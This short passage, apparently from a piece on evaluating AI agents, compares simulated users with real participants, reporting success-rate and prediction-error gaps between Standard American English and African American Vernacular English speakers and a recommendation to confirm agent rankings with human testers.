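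A simulated user that closely matches one group of people may not match another. In Seshadri and colleagues' study, the agent succeeded with 50.6 percent of American participants who spoke Standard American English and 39.4 percent of those who spoke African American Vernacular English. The simulated user's error in predicting success, averaged over the six levels of difficulty, was 11.7 points for the Standard American English speakers and 20.3 for the African American Vernacular English speakers. Both this study and Zhou and colleagues' used people playing a role, and someone whose own holiday is at stake may be more careful about the details, or angrier when they go wrong.

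Zhou and colleagues recommend using simulated users for broad comparisons of agents, then having people repeat a smaller set of easy and hard tasks to see whether the agents still rank in the same order.
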